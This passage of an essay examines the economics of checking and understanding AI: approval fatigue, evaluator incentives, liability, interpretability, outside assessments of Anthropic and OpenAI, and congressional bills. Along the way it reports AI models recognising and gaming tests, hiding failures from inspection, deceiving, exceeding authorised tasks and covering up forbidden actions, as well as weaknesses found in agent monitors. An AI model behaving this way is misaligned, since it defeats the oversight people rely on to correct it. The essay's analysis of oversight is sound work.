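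Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the way companies build agents makes oversight worse. Agents ask for permission so often that users develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading the requests, and long use can also erode users' skills. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, and developers train agents on those approvals as a sign of good work, the agents will produce more of it. The paper reviews other people's research and has no new data, so the loop is a plausible risk that nobody has yet measured.

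They recommend requesting approval only for actions with serious consequences, rotating reviewers between tasks, and no longer rewarding them for the volume of work they approve. Like Yin and colleagues, they suggest planting errors, but they would treat a missed error as a sign that the reviewer needs a break or more training. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge staff.

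One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to assess, while an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment did improve, which offers some support for the objection, but they found out what they had missed. A developer whose code has a hidden error may not find out for months, and may have approved much more code by then.

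### Asking a chatbot what to do

No employer pays people to check the personal advice they get from AI. Anthropic studied about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. After filtering out purely technical ones, it had a Claude model rate each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. It compared some of these ratings with human ratings.

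| | Severe potential for distortion |
|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild potential was much more common, appearing in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each type. The rates were highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In the worrying cases, Claude might confirm a far-fetched theory, declare a partner "toxic" or write a message for the user to send. Users had usually asked for this, and they accepted it with little objection.

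In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion also received more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgements or sent messages it had written, and some of these users said they regretted it. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave favourable ratings. They had not recognised any failure, so they had no prompt to check.

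The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic couldn't say why, though a change in which users leave ratings might explain it. The study can't show how often people check what Claude tells them, because they may ask a friend or a doctor outside the conversation. It also didn't test whether people check less because Claude has become more reliable.

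Following advice is not harmful in itself. *Who's in Charge?*, the full paper on the study, counts deference as disempowering only if it leaves people with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that don't fit their own values. Similarly, a sailor who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars has lost a skill, but can still go where he wants.

### When less checking is sensible

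If checking takes effort and a system is rarely wrong, people should check it less. The reviewer in the earlier example catches 80 per cent of errors at a cost of 80 cents per case. Her check is worth making if

0.8 × (1 − a) × L > $0.80,

where L is the harm that an error does to everyone it affects. When a = 0.99, this means checking only cases where an error would do more than $100 of harm. When a = 0.999, the threshold is $1,000. A mistake in a note about the staff car park is well below either figure and a mistake about chest pain is far above both, so a hospital that checked the two equally would be wasting its reviewers' attention.

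Checking can be worthwhile even when errors are rare, if they are severe. Suppose one ranking in 1,000 is wrong and each error does $100,000 of harm. A check then prevents $80 of harm on average, a hundred times what it costs the reviewer. But if the hospital rewarded her only for right answers, it would have to pay about $1,000 per case to make her check. That is far more than the harm prevented, so the hospital would do better to drop the check. Planting errors and paying her to catch them would cost about 80 cents per case, plus the expense of preparing them.

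One person's experience reveals little about rare errors. If one ranking in 1,000 is wrong, a nurse who checks 500 rankings without making a mistake has a 61 per cent chance of finding no errors. She could reasonably conclude that checking is pointless, and so could most of her colleagues. The hospital can learn more by combining their results, provided that they keep checking.

A small random sample would be enough to show whether the system was getting worse. If the hospital checks 5,000 of its 100,000 rankings a year and one in 1,000 is wrong, reviewers will find about four errors. If a software update raises the rate to one in 100, they will find about 40. The sample would miss most individual errors, but the hospital would know it needed to check more. The sample should be unpredictable, since Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent that can predict what people won't inspect could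 confine its failures to those cases.

Using a second AI to check the first takes little effort, but it works well only if the two systems make different mistakes. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Suppose each agent is wrong in 1 per cent of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in one case in 10,000. If they share half their errors, both are wrong in about one case in 200. Agreement is then much weaker evidence than it seems, particularly if the agents share training data or an underlying model.

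Errors that many organisations share also change how much checking is worthwhile. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms whose AI agents put some of their effort into scoring well on a measure of success instead of doing useful work. Firms can reduce the incentive to do this by checking, for example with hidden software tests, but each improvement costs more than the last. Raising the intensity of checking from 1 to 2 cuts the incentive from 37 to 14 per cent of its original strength but quadruples the cost.

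Firms in this model don't always check too little, because wages rise when all of them check more, which reduces each owner's gain. But firms also share a risk that falls when agents divert less effort. If every firm moved a little spending from extra AI capacity to checking, useful output would at first stay almost the same. The shared risk would then fall, agents would do more useful work, and people could expect smaller losses.

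## Who pays to understand a system that everyone depends on

When firms share the risks of AI, each gains from checks that the others pay for. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same triage system, and a thorough study of its flaws would cost $500,000 and save each hospital $20,000. Together they would save $2 million, four times the cost of the study. But a hospital that bought the study alone would spend $500,000 to save $20,000, so no hospital buys it.

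Published knowledge about a shared system is a public good, because it also helps hospitals that paid nothing for it. Greater dependence on the system makes this knowledge more valuable but doesn't necessarily give anyone a reason to pay for it. If the study would save each of the 100 hospitals $100,000, it would be worth $10 million in total, but no single hospital would pay for it because it would cost more than that hospital would save. A chain that owned 30 of the hospitals would pay even if the study saved each one only $20,000, because its combined savings of $600,000 would exceed the cost. The other 70 hospitals would then benefit for free.

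The supplier could commission the study and add $5,000 to each hospital's bill. It has a reason to if hospitals will pay more for a well-studied system. But if hospitals can't tell whether a system is well studied or just well advertised, a supplier that skips the study can charge less and win their business.

### Evaluators and free riders

Lo and Zhao examine the same problem for whole populations. In their model, AI lineages that help people have fewer resources left for copying themselves. People can make up for this by restoring the helpful lineages first after a shared failure, but only if they can tell which ones are helpful.

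People who restore failed AI systems have to be good at telling which ones are helpful. Suppose a failure happens in 2 per cent of training cycles, and helping people uses 10 per cent of an AI system's resources. Even if the systems can't recover on their own, selection favours helpful behaviour only if people restore more than about 86 per cent of the helpful systems and less than 14 per cent of the others. If people make this distinction perfectly, about 20 per cent of AI activity ends up helpful.

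Telling the systems apart takes effort. Lo and Zhao therefore divide people into evaluators, who make that effort, and everyone else, who restores AI systems at random. Evaluators become more common if

κΛfβ > c.

β is the benefit of helpful AI activity, f is the share of AI activity that is helpful, and Λ is exposure, or how strongly AI affects people's lives. κ is the private share, the part of the benefit that only evaluators receive, and c is the cost of evaluating.

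If everyone shares the benefit equally, κ is zero and evaluators always do worse than free riders, however useful their work is. The harm AI does is not in the condition because it affects evaluators and free riders alike. People could therefore stand to lose a lot from harmful AI and still have no individual reason to evaluate it.

Now suppose that κ is 0.1, β is 100, c is 1 and evaluators never make mistakes. With the failure rate and costs above, no AI activity is helpful until 71 per cent of people evaluate. The helpful share then rises to about 8 per cent when 80 per cent evaluate, and to 20 per cent when everyone does. Evaluation pays only above these levels:

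| Exposure to AI (Λ) | Helpful share of AI activity needed | Share of people who must evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 25% | Impossible |
| 1 | 10% | 83% |
| 2 | 5% | 77% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 74% |

The last column gives the critical mass of evaluators. Below it, people lose more by evaluating than they gain, so some stop. AI then becomes less helpful, which makes evaluating even less worthwhile, until nobody does it. Above the critical mass, evaluation spreads to everyone.

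Greater exposure lowers the critical mass, so dependence can strengthen the motive to understand AI. A society in which 80 per cent of people evaluate would lose its evaluators if exposure stayed at 1, but keep them if exposure were 2. Timing matters too. If exposure rises slowly, most evaluators may have given up by the time evaluation would have paid. (Exposure is not quite the same as dependence, since AI could strongly affect people who had good alternatives to it, but the two will often rise together.)

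*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a bleaker model by Ely and Szentes, in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. If people can't perfectly tell which machines copy themselves too much, those machines take over in every stable outcome and human consumption falls to zero.

### Too little independence for control

People who can manage without AI are in a better position to restrict it. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao ask how much of this independence natural selection would preserve. In their model, independence reduces the number of children people have in normal times, but when AI fails, only independent people have children. Selection favours a level of independence equal to the chance of a failure in each human generation divided by the fraction by which independence reduces the number of children in normal times, up to a maximum of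 100 per cent.

Suppose independence puts people at a 30 per cent disadvantage, AI fails in one training cycle in 500, and each human generation spans 50 cycles. The chance of a failure is then about 9.5 per cent per generation, so selection favours 32 per cent independence. In Lo and Zhao's example, people need 40 per cent independence to penalise self-serving AI systems so heavily that complying benefits those systems more. If AI failed in one cycle in 100, people would stay fully independent. More reliable AI can therefore lead people to keep too little independence to control it, even though that level suits their own interests.

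Taken literally, these results are little help in predicting the next few years. A human generation lasts 25 to 30 years, and in Lo and Zhao's simulations, AI systems typically took 600 to 2,200 training cycles, or 12 to 45 human generations, to get close to the behaviour that selection favoured. Companies and governments set their audit budgets by arguing, copying one another and passing laws. Lo and Zhao acknowledge leaving out complex institutions and collective decisions, and they describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions.

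The model is more useful as a description of incentives. A company that evaluates AI carefully while its rivals get most of the benefit has higher costs than they do this year, regardless of what happens over the next thousand years. But unlike genes, people can foresee the problem and change the incentives. If taxes pay the evaluators' salaries, everyone shares the cost, and companies that evaluate AI no longer fall behind.

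### Why unchecked AI can be profitable

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to companies. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) They expect the cost of doing work with AI to fall much faster than the cost of verifying it. More computing power makes the work cheaper, while in their model the cost of verifying a task is

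wt/S,

where w is the reviewer's pay, t is how long it takes for a mistake to show, and S is the reviewer's experience. A programming error may show in milliseconds, but a bad investment can take years, and somebody has to answer for it in the meantime. Experienced reviewers are faster, but they can also charge more. If a reviewer is twice as fast as a colleague and earns three times as much per hour, each check costs 50 per cent more.

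Companies may find it profitable to skip worthwhile checks when they pay for only part of the harm those checks would prevent. Suppose using AI saves a company $50 per case. A $30 check would prevent an average of $60 in harm, but the company pays for only a fifth of that harm, or $12. It makes $38 per case without the check and $20 with it. Counting everyone's gains and losses, each case loses $10 without the check and gains $20 with it. The company would profit from checking only if it had to pay for more than half the harm.

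Catalini and colleagues add that checking is partly a public good, because other companies can use the resulting tools, precedents and knowledge about how AI fails.

The supply of reviewers may also shrink. People learn to judge work partly by doing the routine tasks that AI now does. A company can save money by hiring no juniors and recruiting experienced reviewers that other companies trained, but if every company does this, there will eventually be nobody to recruit. Catalini and colleagues cite research finding that employment of early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by 16 per cent relative to less exposed ones. The decline fits their argument, but it is too early to know whether it will cause a shortage of reviewers.

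Each time experienced reviewers correct an AI system, they produce data that can train the system to replace them. Catalini and colleagues call this the codifier's curse. Reviewers might all be better off if they withheld some of this data, but a reviewer who refused alone would lose the work to someone else.

### Whether AI can do the checking

This forecast depends heavily on how much of the checking people have to do. Catalini and colleagues accept that AI can check AI cheaply, and that some results, such as mathematical proofs, are easy to verify. But they assume an AI checker shares so many blind spots with the system it checks that companies become falsely confident and alignment gets worse.

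Some evidence suggests that AI models share blind spots. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as they became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more similar mistakes among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer.

But the overlap is far from complete. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.25 between the errors of models judging the same claims, where 0 means that errors are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide. If two such models are each wrong in 10 per cent of cases, both are wrong in about 3 per cent, so the second could flag roughly two-thirds of the first one's errors. It might flag fewer when checking work the first model wrote, because their errors may then be more closely related.

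An AI checker also needs a standard to check against. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that an AI reviewer given only a piece of code can check whether the code is consistent with itself, but not whether it does what its author wanted. If people write down what the code should do, an AI system can apply that standard thousands of times.

Checking can become cheap when a clear test exists, as it does in computer security. Markovic (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* that, in one run, an OpenAI system built 948 working attacks on the core of the Linux operating system and wrote a patch for each flaw. The run cost $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 per flaw. The test for an attack is whether it takes over the machine.

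People still have to decide what to do with the results. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a free data-transfer program with many billions of installations. In February 2026 he ended curl's cash rewards for reporting flaws after a flood of AI-written reports, many describing invented flaws. Later reports were much better, but they were numerous and each took hours or days to assess. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) described them as easy to generate and hard to process, and said they rarely included fixes.

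Catalini and colleagues are probably too pessimistic about finding errors where a quick, objective test exists. Their argument is stronger for a company's strategy, or for a triage ranking whose effect on the patient may not be clear for weeks. Even in security, AI has so far left maintainers with a lot of work, and the people who send the reports don't have to do it.

### Air crashes and Heartbleed

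Civil aviation is a good example of a society paying to understand something it depends on. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up over the Mediterranean within three months. British investigators put another Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure until metal fatigue tore it open. The inquiry published its findings, which rival manufacturers could use to build safer aircraft.

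International rules now require an investigation after a serious air accident, to prevent another one and not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't fine anyone, and the law keeps its conclusions about their cause out of lawsuits for damages. Pilots can also report their own mistakes in confidence to a NASA programme. Both arrangements make it less risky for people to share what they know.

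OpenSSL is free software that much of the web uses to encrypt traffic. In 2012, a new version contained a flaw later named Heartbleed. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim that it was much longer, and get back whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which could include passwords. The flaw remained for two years, until researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found it in 2014.

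Companies worth billions of dollars relied on OpenSSL, but the project had one full-time developer. Steve Marquess, who managed its finances, wrote after the Heartbleed bug became public in 2014 that the project typically received about $2,000 a year in donations, besides what it earned from contracts. About a dozen technology companies then pledged at least $100,000 a year each to support OpenSSL and similar projects. They could have afforded this earlier, but each could use OpenSSL without paying.

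Three differences help explain why aviation did better. A plane crash is impossible to overlook, while an attacker using Heartbleed left almost no trace in a server's ordinary records. Airlines owe compensation for passengers' deaths and lose customers after a crash, while OpenSSL's licence disclaimed liability and people whose passwords leaked could rarely prove how. A crash also brings in investigators with the money and authority to find the cause, but no similar body was responsible for software that half the internet might be using.

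Aviation's system can also fail. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after American regulators had left much of the safety approval to Boeing employees. The regulators depended on the company's expertise to judge its own product, and the same could easily happen with AI.

Some harm from AI will be as visible as a plane crash. If a self-driving lorry hits a bus, everyone will want to know why. But if a triage system gives chest pain too low a priority, each hospital may see only one or two extra deaths a year, among patients who were already very ill. The pattern would appear only if someone combined the records of many hospitals, so a body that investigates AI accidents would have to look for them as well as respond to them.

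Sharing the findings could be harder too. Publishing the cause of a crash helps other airlines and harms nobody, but publishing a security flaw can help attackers. OpenAI and Anthropic have confirmed that their unreleased models found the cryptographic weaknesses behind a warning from the US National Security Agency. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies won't publish their methods. Secrecy may well be sensible here, but it leaves everyone else dependent on two companies' understanding of the problem. A trusted public body could examine such methods without publishing them.

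### Liability and insurance

Liability gives companies a reason to pay for understanding that mostly benefits others. The company that skipped a $30 check in the earlier example would run it if the law made the company pay for the full $60 of harm. For AI agents, the law first has to decide who is liable. Hadfield and Koh suggest registering each agent to a person or company that is responsible for everything the agent does.

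Hadfield and Koh also warn that courts seldom hold people liable for harm they couldn't have foreseen or prevented, and that an agent with general instructions, such as to make a million dollars, may do things nobody foresaw. A rule based on foresight could reward ignorance, since a company that never studied its agent would foresee less. Strict liability, which applies whether or not the company was careless, avoids this problem, although they note that it too tends to acquire exceptions for unforeseeable events.

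Liability also works poorly when the harm exceeds the company's assets. Suppose a supplier has assets worth $50 million, and its system has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the supplier can lose only its assets, so its own expected loss is $500,000 a year. It has no financial reason to spend more than that each year to remove the risk.

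Compulsory insurance could help, because insurers would pay the claims and set premiums to cover them. They might offer discounts to suppliers that let independent engineers examine their systems, so suppliers would save money immediately by making their systems better understood. But Catalini and colleagues point out that insurers can't price these risks without standard incident reports and reliable records of what AI systems did. Someone has to fund those reports and records before the insurance market can support further study.

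Insurance works best when claims don't all arrive together. If 1,000 hospitals use different triage systems and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of a $1 million claim, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If they all use one system, with a 1 per cent chance a year of failing at every hospital at once, the insurer will usually pay nothing and occasionally owe $1 billion. The average is $10 million a year either way, but far fewer insurers could survive the second case. Private insurance is weakest when everyone depends on the same AI. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that private capital may be unable to insure the largest risks.

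Penalties can also be too heavy. Suppose good behaviour reduces an AI system's growth by 10 per cent, faking it reduces growth by 15 per cent, and evaluators misjudge one system in ten. In Lo and Zhao's model, good behaviour then does best only if the penalty for bad behaviour is between about 12 and 56 per cent of a system's growth. Open misbehaviour does best if the penalty is lighter, and faking does best if it is heavier, because a system that behaves well still risks a severe penalty by mistake, while in the model one that fakes well is never penalised. If evaluators misjudged only one system in 20, no penalty would be too heavy. A legal system that punishes harshly therefore needs good evaluation more than a lenient one does.

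### Paying with public money

Governments can also pay directly for efforts to understand AI. Catalini and colleagues want them to fund shared records of AI failures, open tests, interpretability research and independent experts who look for flaws. They also want governments to subsidise simulated practice, so that people can still become competent reviewers when AI does the junior work. Companies have little reason to provide these services for one another.

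Private companies sometimes provide a public good if they get enough out of it themselves. The security company AISLE used AI to find 12 new flaws in OpenSSL, which the project fixed in January (AISLE, 2026). According to a company post that Schneier on Security quotes in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, AISLE found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws that received official 2025 numbers. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* also credits AISLE researchers and one from Anthropic with both finding and fixing a flaw. The whole web benefits from this work, but AISLE also gets publicity for its product, which is the kind of private share that κ measures in Lo and Zhao's model.

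Publicity is a poor guide to which software most needs checking, because a famous library attracts attention that an obscure but equally important program may not. In October 2026 many websites went down in a single week because of flaws in PHP, a free programming language used by nearly 70 per cent of sites. Quintin (2026), of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, responded in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* by calling for such software to be funded, twelve years after the Heartbleed bug had shown the same need.

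AI companies have far more money than OpenSSL had, and they want their products to work, so they will fund research into faults that customers notice and complain about. Public money would do more good if it went to research on faults that customers can't see, that appear only across many users, or that mainly hurt people who aren't customers.

A levy on the use of AI would be one way to raise the money. If each of the 100 hospitals paid $5,000 a year through its supplier's bill, they could fund a $500,000 study every year, and none could avoid paying by waiting for the others to pay. If the levy rose with the number of patients the system sorted, the budget for understanding the system would grow as the hospitals relied on it more.

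## Whether the motive to understand AI is weakening in practice

Without a levy to fund it, research into AI depends on what companies, governments and individuals want to know, which may change as they hand AI more work. Among American companies with at least 250 employees, the share using AI rose from 33 per cent in January 2026 to 42 per cent in August, according to government figures cited in *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026), a study of the world's largest companies.

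The motive to understand AI doesn't seem to have weakened overall during this time. Developers worked harder to explain their models' misbehaviour, and members of Congress proposed sending inspectors into AI companies. But most of this activity followed accidents and warnings, and there is much less sign of it among companies and people who only use AI.

Dependence and alarm, as motives for understanding AI, lead to different predictions. If people want to understand AI because they depend on it, those who would find it hardest to give up should be trying hardest to understand it. If they want to understand it because they are alarmed, interest should rise after an incident and may fade as news coverage declines.

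### Developers give up on complete understanding

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that powerful AI systems will be so central to the economy and national security that it is "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". He expected such systems, as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", perhaps as soon as 2026 or 2027. He explained that a model's behaviour emerges from training and isn't programmed line by line, so nobody can say exactly why a model chooses one word over another, or rule out that it has learned to deceive.

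Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, but it was far from that goal. Its researchers had found over 30 million "features", internal patterns that stand for concepts, in one medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion.

Two leading teams have since stopped making complete understanding their main aim. Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025, and Neel Nanda explained the reasons in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. One was an episode at Anthropic, whose tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had detected that it was being tested. Researchers measured the difference between its internal activity on a prompt about being tested and on a prompt about talking to a real user.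 When they subtracted that difference from the model's internal activity, it seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, and the results became informative again.

Nanda argued that this crude method worked where years of ambitious reverse engineering had not helped. His own team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, the technique Anthropic used to find 30 million features. The autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simpler tools were better at detecting a concept the researchers already had in mind.

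Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrated on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that reading a model's written reasoning was becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic also needed to explain incidents in which its models had attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

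This narrower aim doesn't show a weaker motive, because the teams now favour information that could change a decision soon, as they should if they judge information by its value to their decisions. They may regret this if a question that looked useless in 2026 turns out to matter in 2029. Lindsey's reasons have more to do with alarm than with dependence, though the two are hard to separate because a model that does more work has more opportunities to cause an incident.

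Events at OpenAI followed the same order. In the summer of 2026, its staff were rushing to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Its leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke several times with Goodfire, a start-up that studies why models behave as they do. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* gives one of the few public clues to how much a developer values understanding its models. A price under discussion is weak evidence of what OpenAI would spend, but it would probably not have discussed a purchase of this size if it had lost interest in understanding its models.

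### Whether customers want explanations or reliability

Amodei also expected explanations to have commercial value. Lenders can't use an opaque model where the law requires them to explain mortgage decisions, and Anthropic planned to use interpretability to gain an advantage in industries that value explanations. He said competitors who disliked this plan should also invest more in interpretability.

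But this demand comes from the law, and a lender free to refuse applicants without giving reasons would mostly want to know who will repay. Similarly, a hospital would probably choose an opaque triage system with few errors over a well-explained one with many. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Ha-Chi Tran (2026) argues that commercial and geopolitical competition both favour performance over explanation. One of Tran's examples is Tesla, which has kept using opaque neural networks to drive its cars despite repeated controversies over safety.

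Legal demand for explanations may not produce much understanding either. Many explanation methods construct a plausible account after the model has decided, and Tran cites research in which different methods gave contradictory accounts of the same output. A lender could satisfy a regulator with a list of reasons that had little to do with how the model worked.

Even so, customers who want only reliability may pay for understanding, because ordinary tests are getting worse at measuring reliability. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), warns that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Suppose a model makes a serious error in 1 per cent of real cases, but recognises nine tests in ten and makes no errors in those. In 1,000 tests, its developer should expect one error instead of ten,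 and has a 37 per cent chance of seeing none. Even a customer with no interest in how models work would value highly a tool that stopped the model from recognising tests.

Safety tests can still change a commercial decision. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

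This is evidence that OpenAI had a motive to understand its model, and OpenAI also learned something and acted on it. But no hospital or software company had come to rely on GPT-6.1 Astra, so withdrawing it mostly cost OpenAI sales, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The tests also showed what the model did, but not necessarily why. The case is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if it found the same fault in a model that millions of people used at work.

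### What outsiders could see at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If AI helps to build its successors faster, people have less time to understand each one.

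METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain and wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

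Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it could freely share its main conclusions about risk. The public therefore received what Aghion and Tirole call soft information, although the evidence was hard information inside Anthropic.

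The redactions show that a company can have a strong motive to understand its AI and an equally strong one to keep that understanding from competitors. They don't show that Anthropic wanted to know less about its own progress, since it gave METR access and extensive private data. Publishing everything wouldn't have settled the question of Anthropic's progress, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to interpret it.

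Two versions of an Anthropic report show why outsiders might still want the evidence. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was probably too high, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. A reader who saw only the public version would probably have guessed a lower number.

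METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The timing doesn't prove that METR changed Anthropic's view. But METR (2026) had judged in May that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, which shows that outsiders can find weaknesses in a company's account of its own risks.

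OpenAI has begun to admit outsiders too. In November 2026, it named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site project to find out how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Earlier that autumn, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

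Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the project because nobody had forced OpenAI to do it, but thought it fell short of Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. At least for METR, the best-known evaluator, money is probably less of an obstacle than access. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but it can't study a company's private data without permission, and a developer that dislikes its findings can refuse next time. Evaluators therefore need developers more than developers need any one evaluator, which is the kind of imbalance Emerson described.

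### Bills before Congress

A law could give inspectors access without permission. By early December 2026, members of the United States Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

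None of these was law, so they have produced no results. They are evidence that some legislators want to understand AI better, and they would give the government more ability to do so. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start. If Anthropic kept improving its models at twice the earlier pace, those 18 months would bring as much progress as three years did before.

OpenAI made its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra before anyone relied on the model, and pre-release approval would come at the same stage. Blocking a model already in use would be much harder.

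Some of the resistance to withdrawing a model would come from inside the government. A military that relies on a model has good reason both to investigate its faults and to resist its withdrawal. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic doesn't show which reason is stronger, because it was about permitted uses of the models, not how they work.

Lawmakers also depend on AI companies for expertise. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that the bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Companies have a legitimate role in writing such laws because they know their models best,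 but a government that can't judge a model for itself will also struggle to judge the company's advice on how to regulate it. The danger that a state would go easy on AI companies because it needed their taxes is still a prediction, with no clear case so far.

Tran expects governments to rely more on audits and certificates than on explanations of how models work, and compares this with medicines, which regulators can approve after trials without fully knowing why they work. The comparison is weakest for models that recognise tests, because they may behave better when tested than in ordinary use, which drugs can't do.

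### What the largest companies disclose

Most companies that use AI didn't build it, and their public documents give little sign that they are trying to understand it. Saeri and colleagues studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They searched 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, for acknowledgements of 24 kinds of AI risk. A language model made the first classification, and people checked each result. Thirty-two of the largest 100 companies acknowledged no AI risk, and Saeri and colleagues estimate that the same is true of 62 per cent of the largest 1,000.

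The researchers compared these results with experts' ratings of how vulnerable each sector was to each risk:

| Risk acknowledged | Largest 100 | Those in "extremely vulnerable" sectors | Those in "moderately vulnerable" sectors | Largest 1,000 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 59% | 31% | 18.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 56% | 23% | 16.1% |
| Difficulty of understanding or explaining AI decisions | 19% | 23% | 16% | 7.3% |
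| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% | 13% | 2% | 1.5% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% | 10% | 0% | 0.4% |

These ratings offer some evidence about dependence, because experts rated a sector as more vulnerable if its people and operations depended more on AI. Across all risks, each extra point on the five-point scale was associated with a 7.4 percentage point increase in the chance that a company among the 100 largest acknowledged the risk. Companies that depend more on AI may therefore pay more attention to its dangers, but the scale also measured how badly a sector would suffer from the harm, so higher stakes alone could explain the pattern. For the difficulty of explaining AI decisions, the gap between 23 and 16 per cent is small enough that it could be due to chance.

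In 77 per cent of cases, even the most vulnerable companies didn't acknowledge a risk. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose models among the largest 100 companies, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination as a risk and 15 per cent acknowledged misaligned AI. OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the sample because neither was listed when the researchers chose it.

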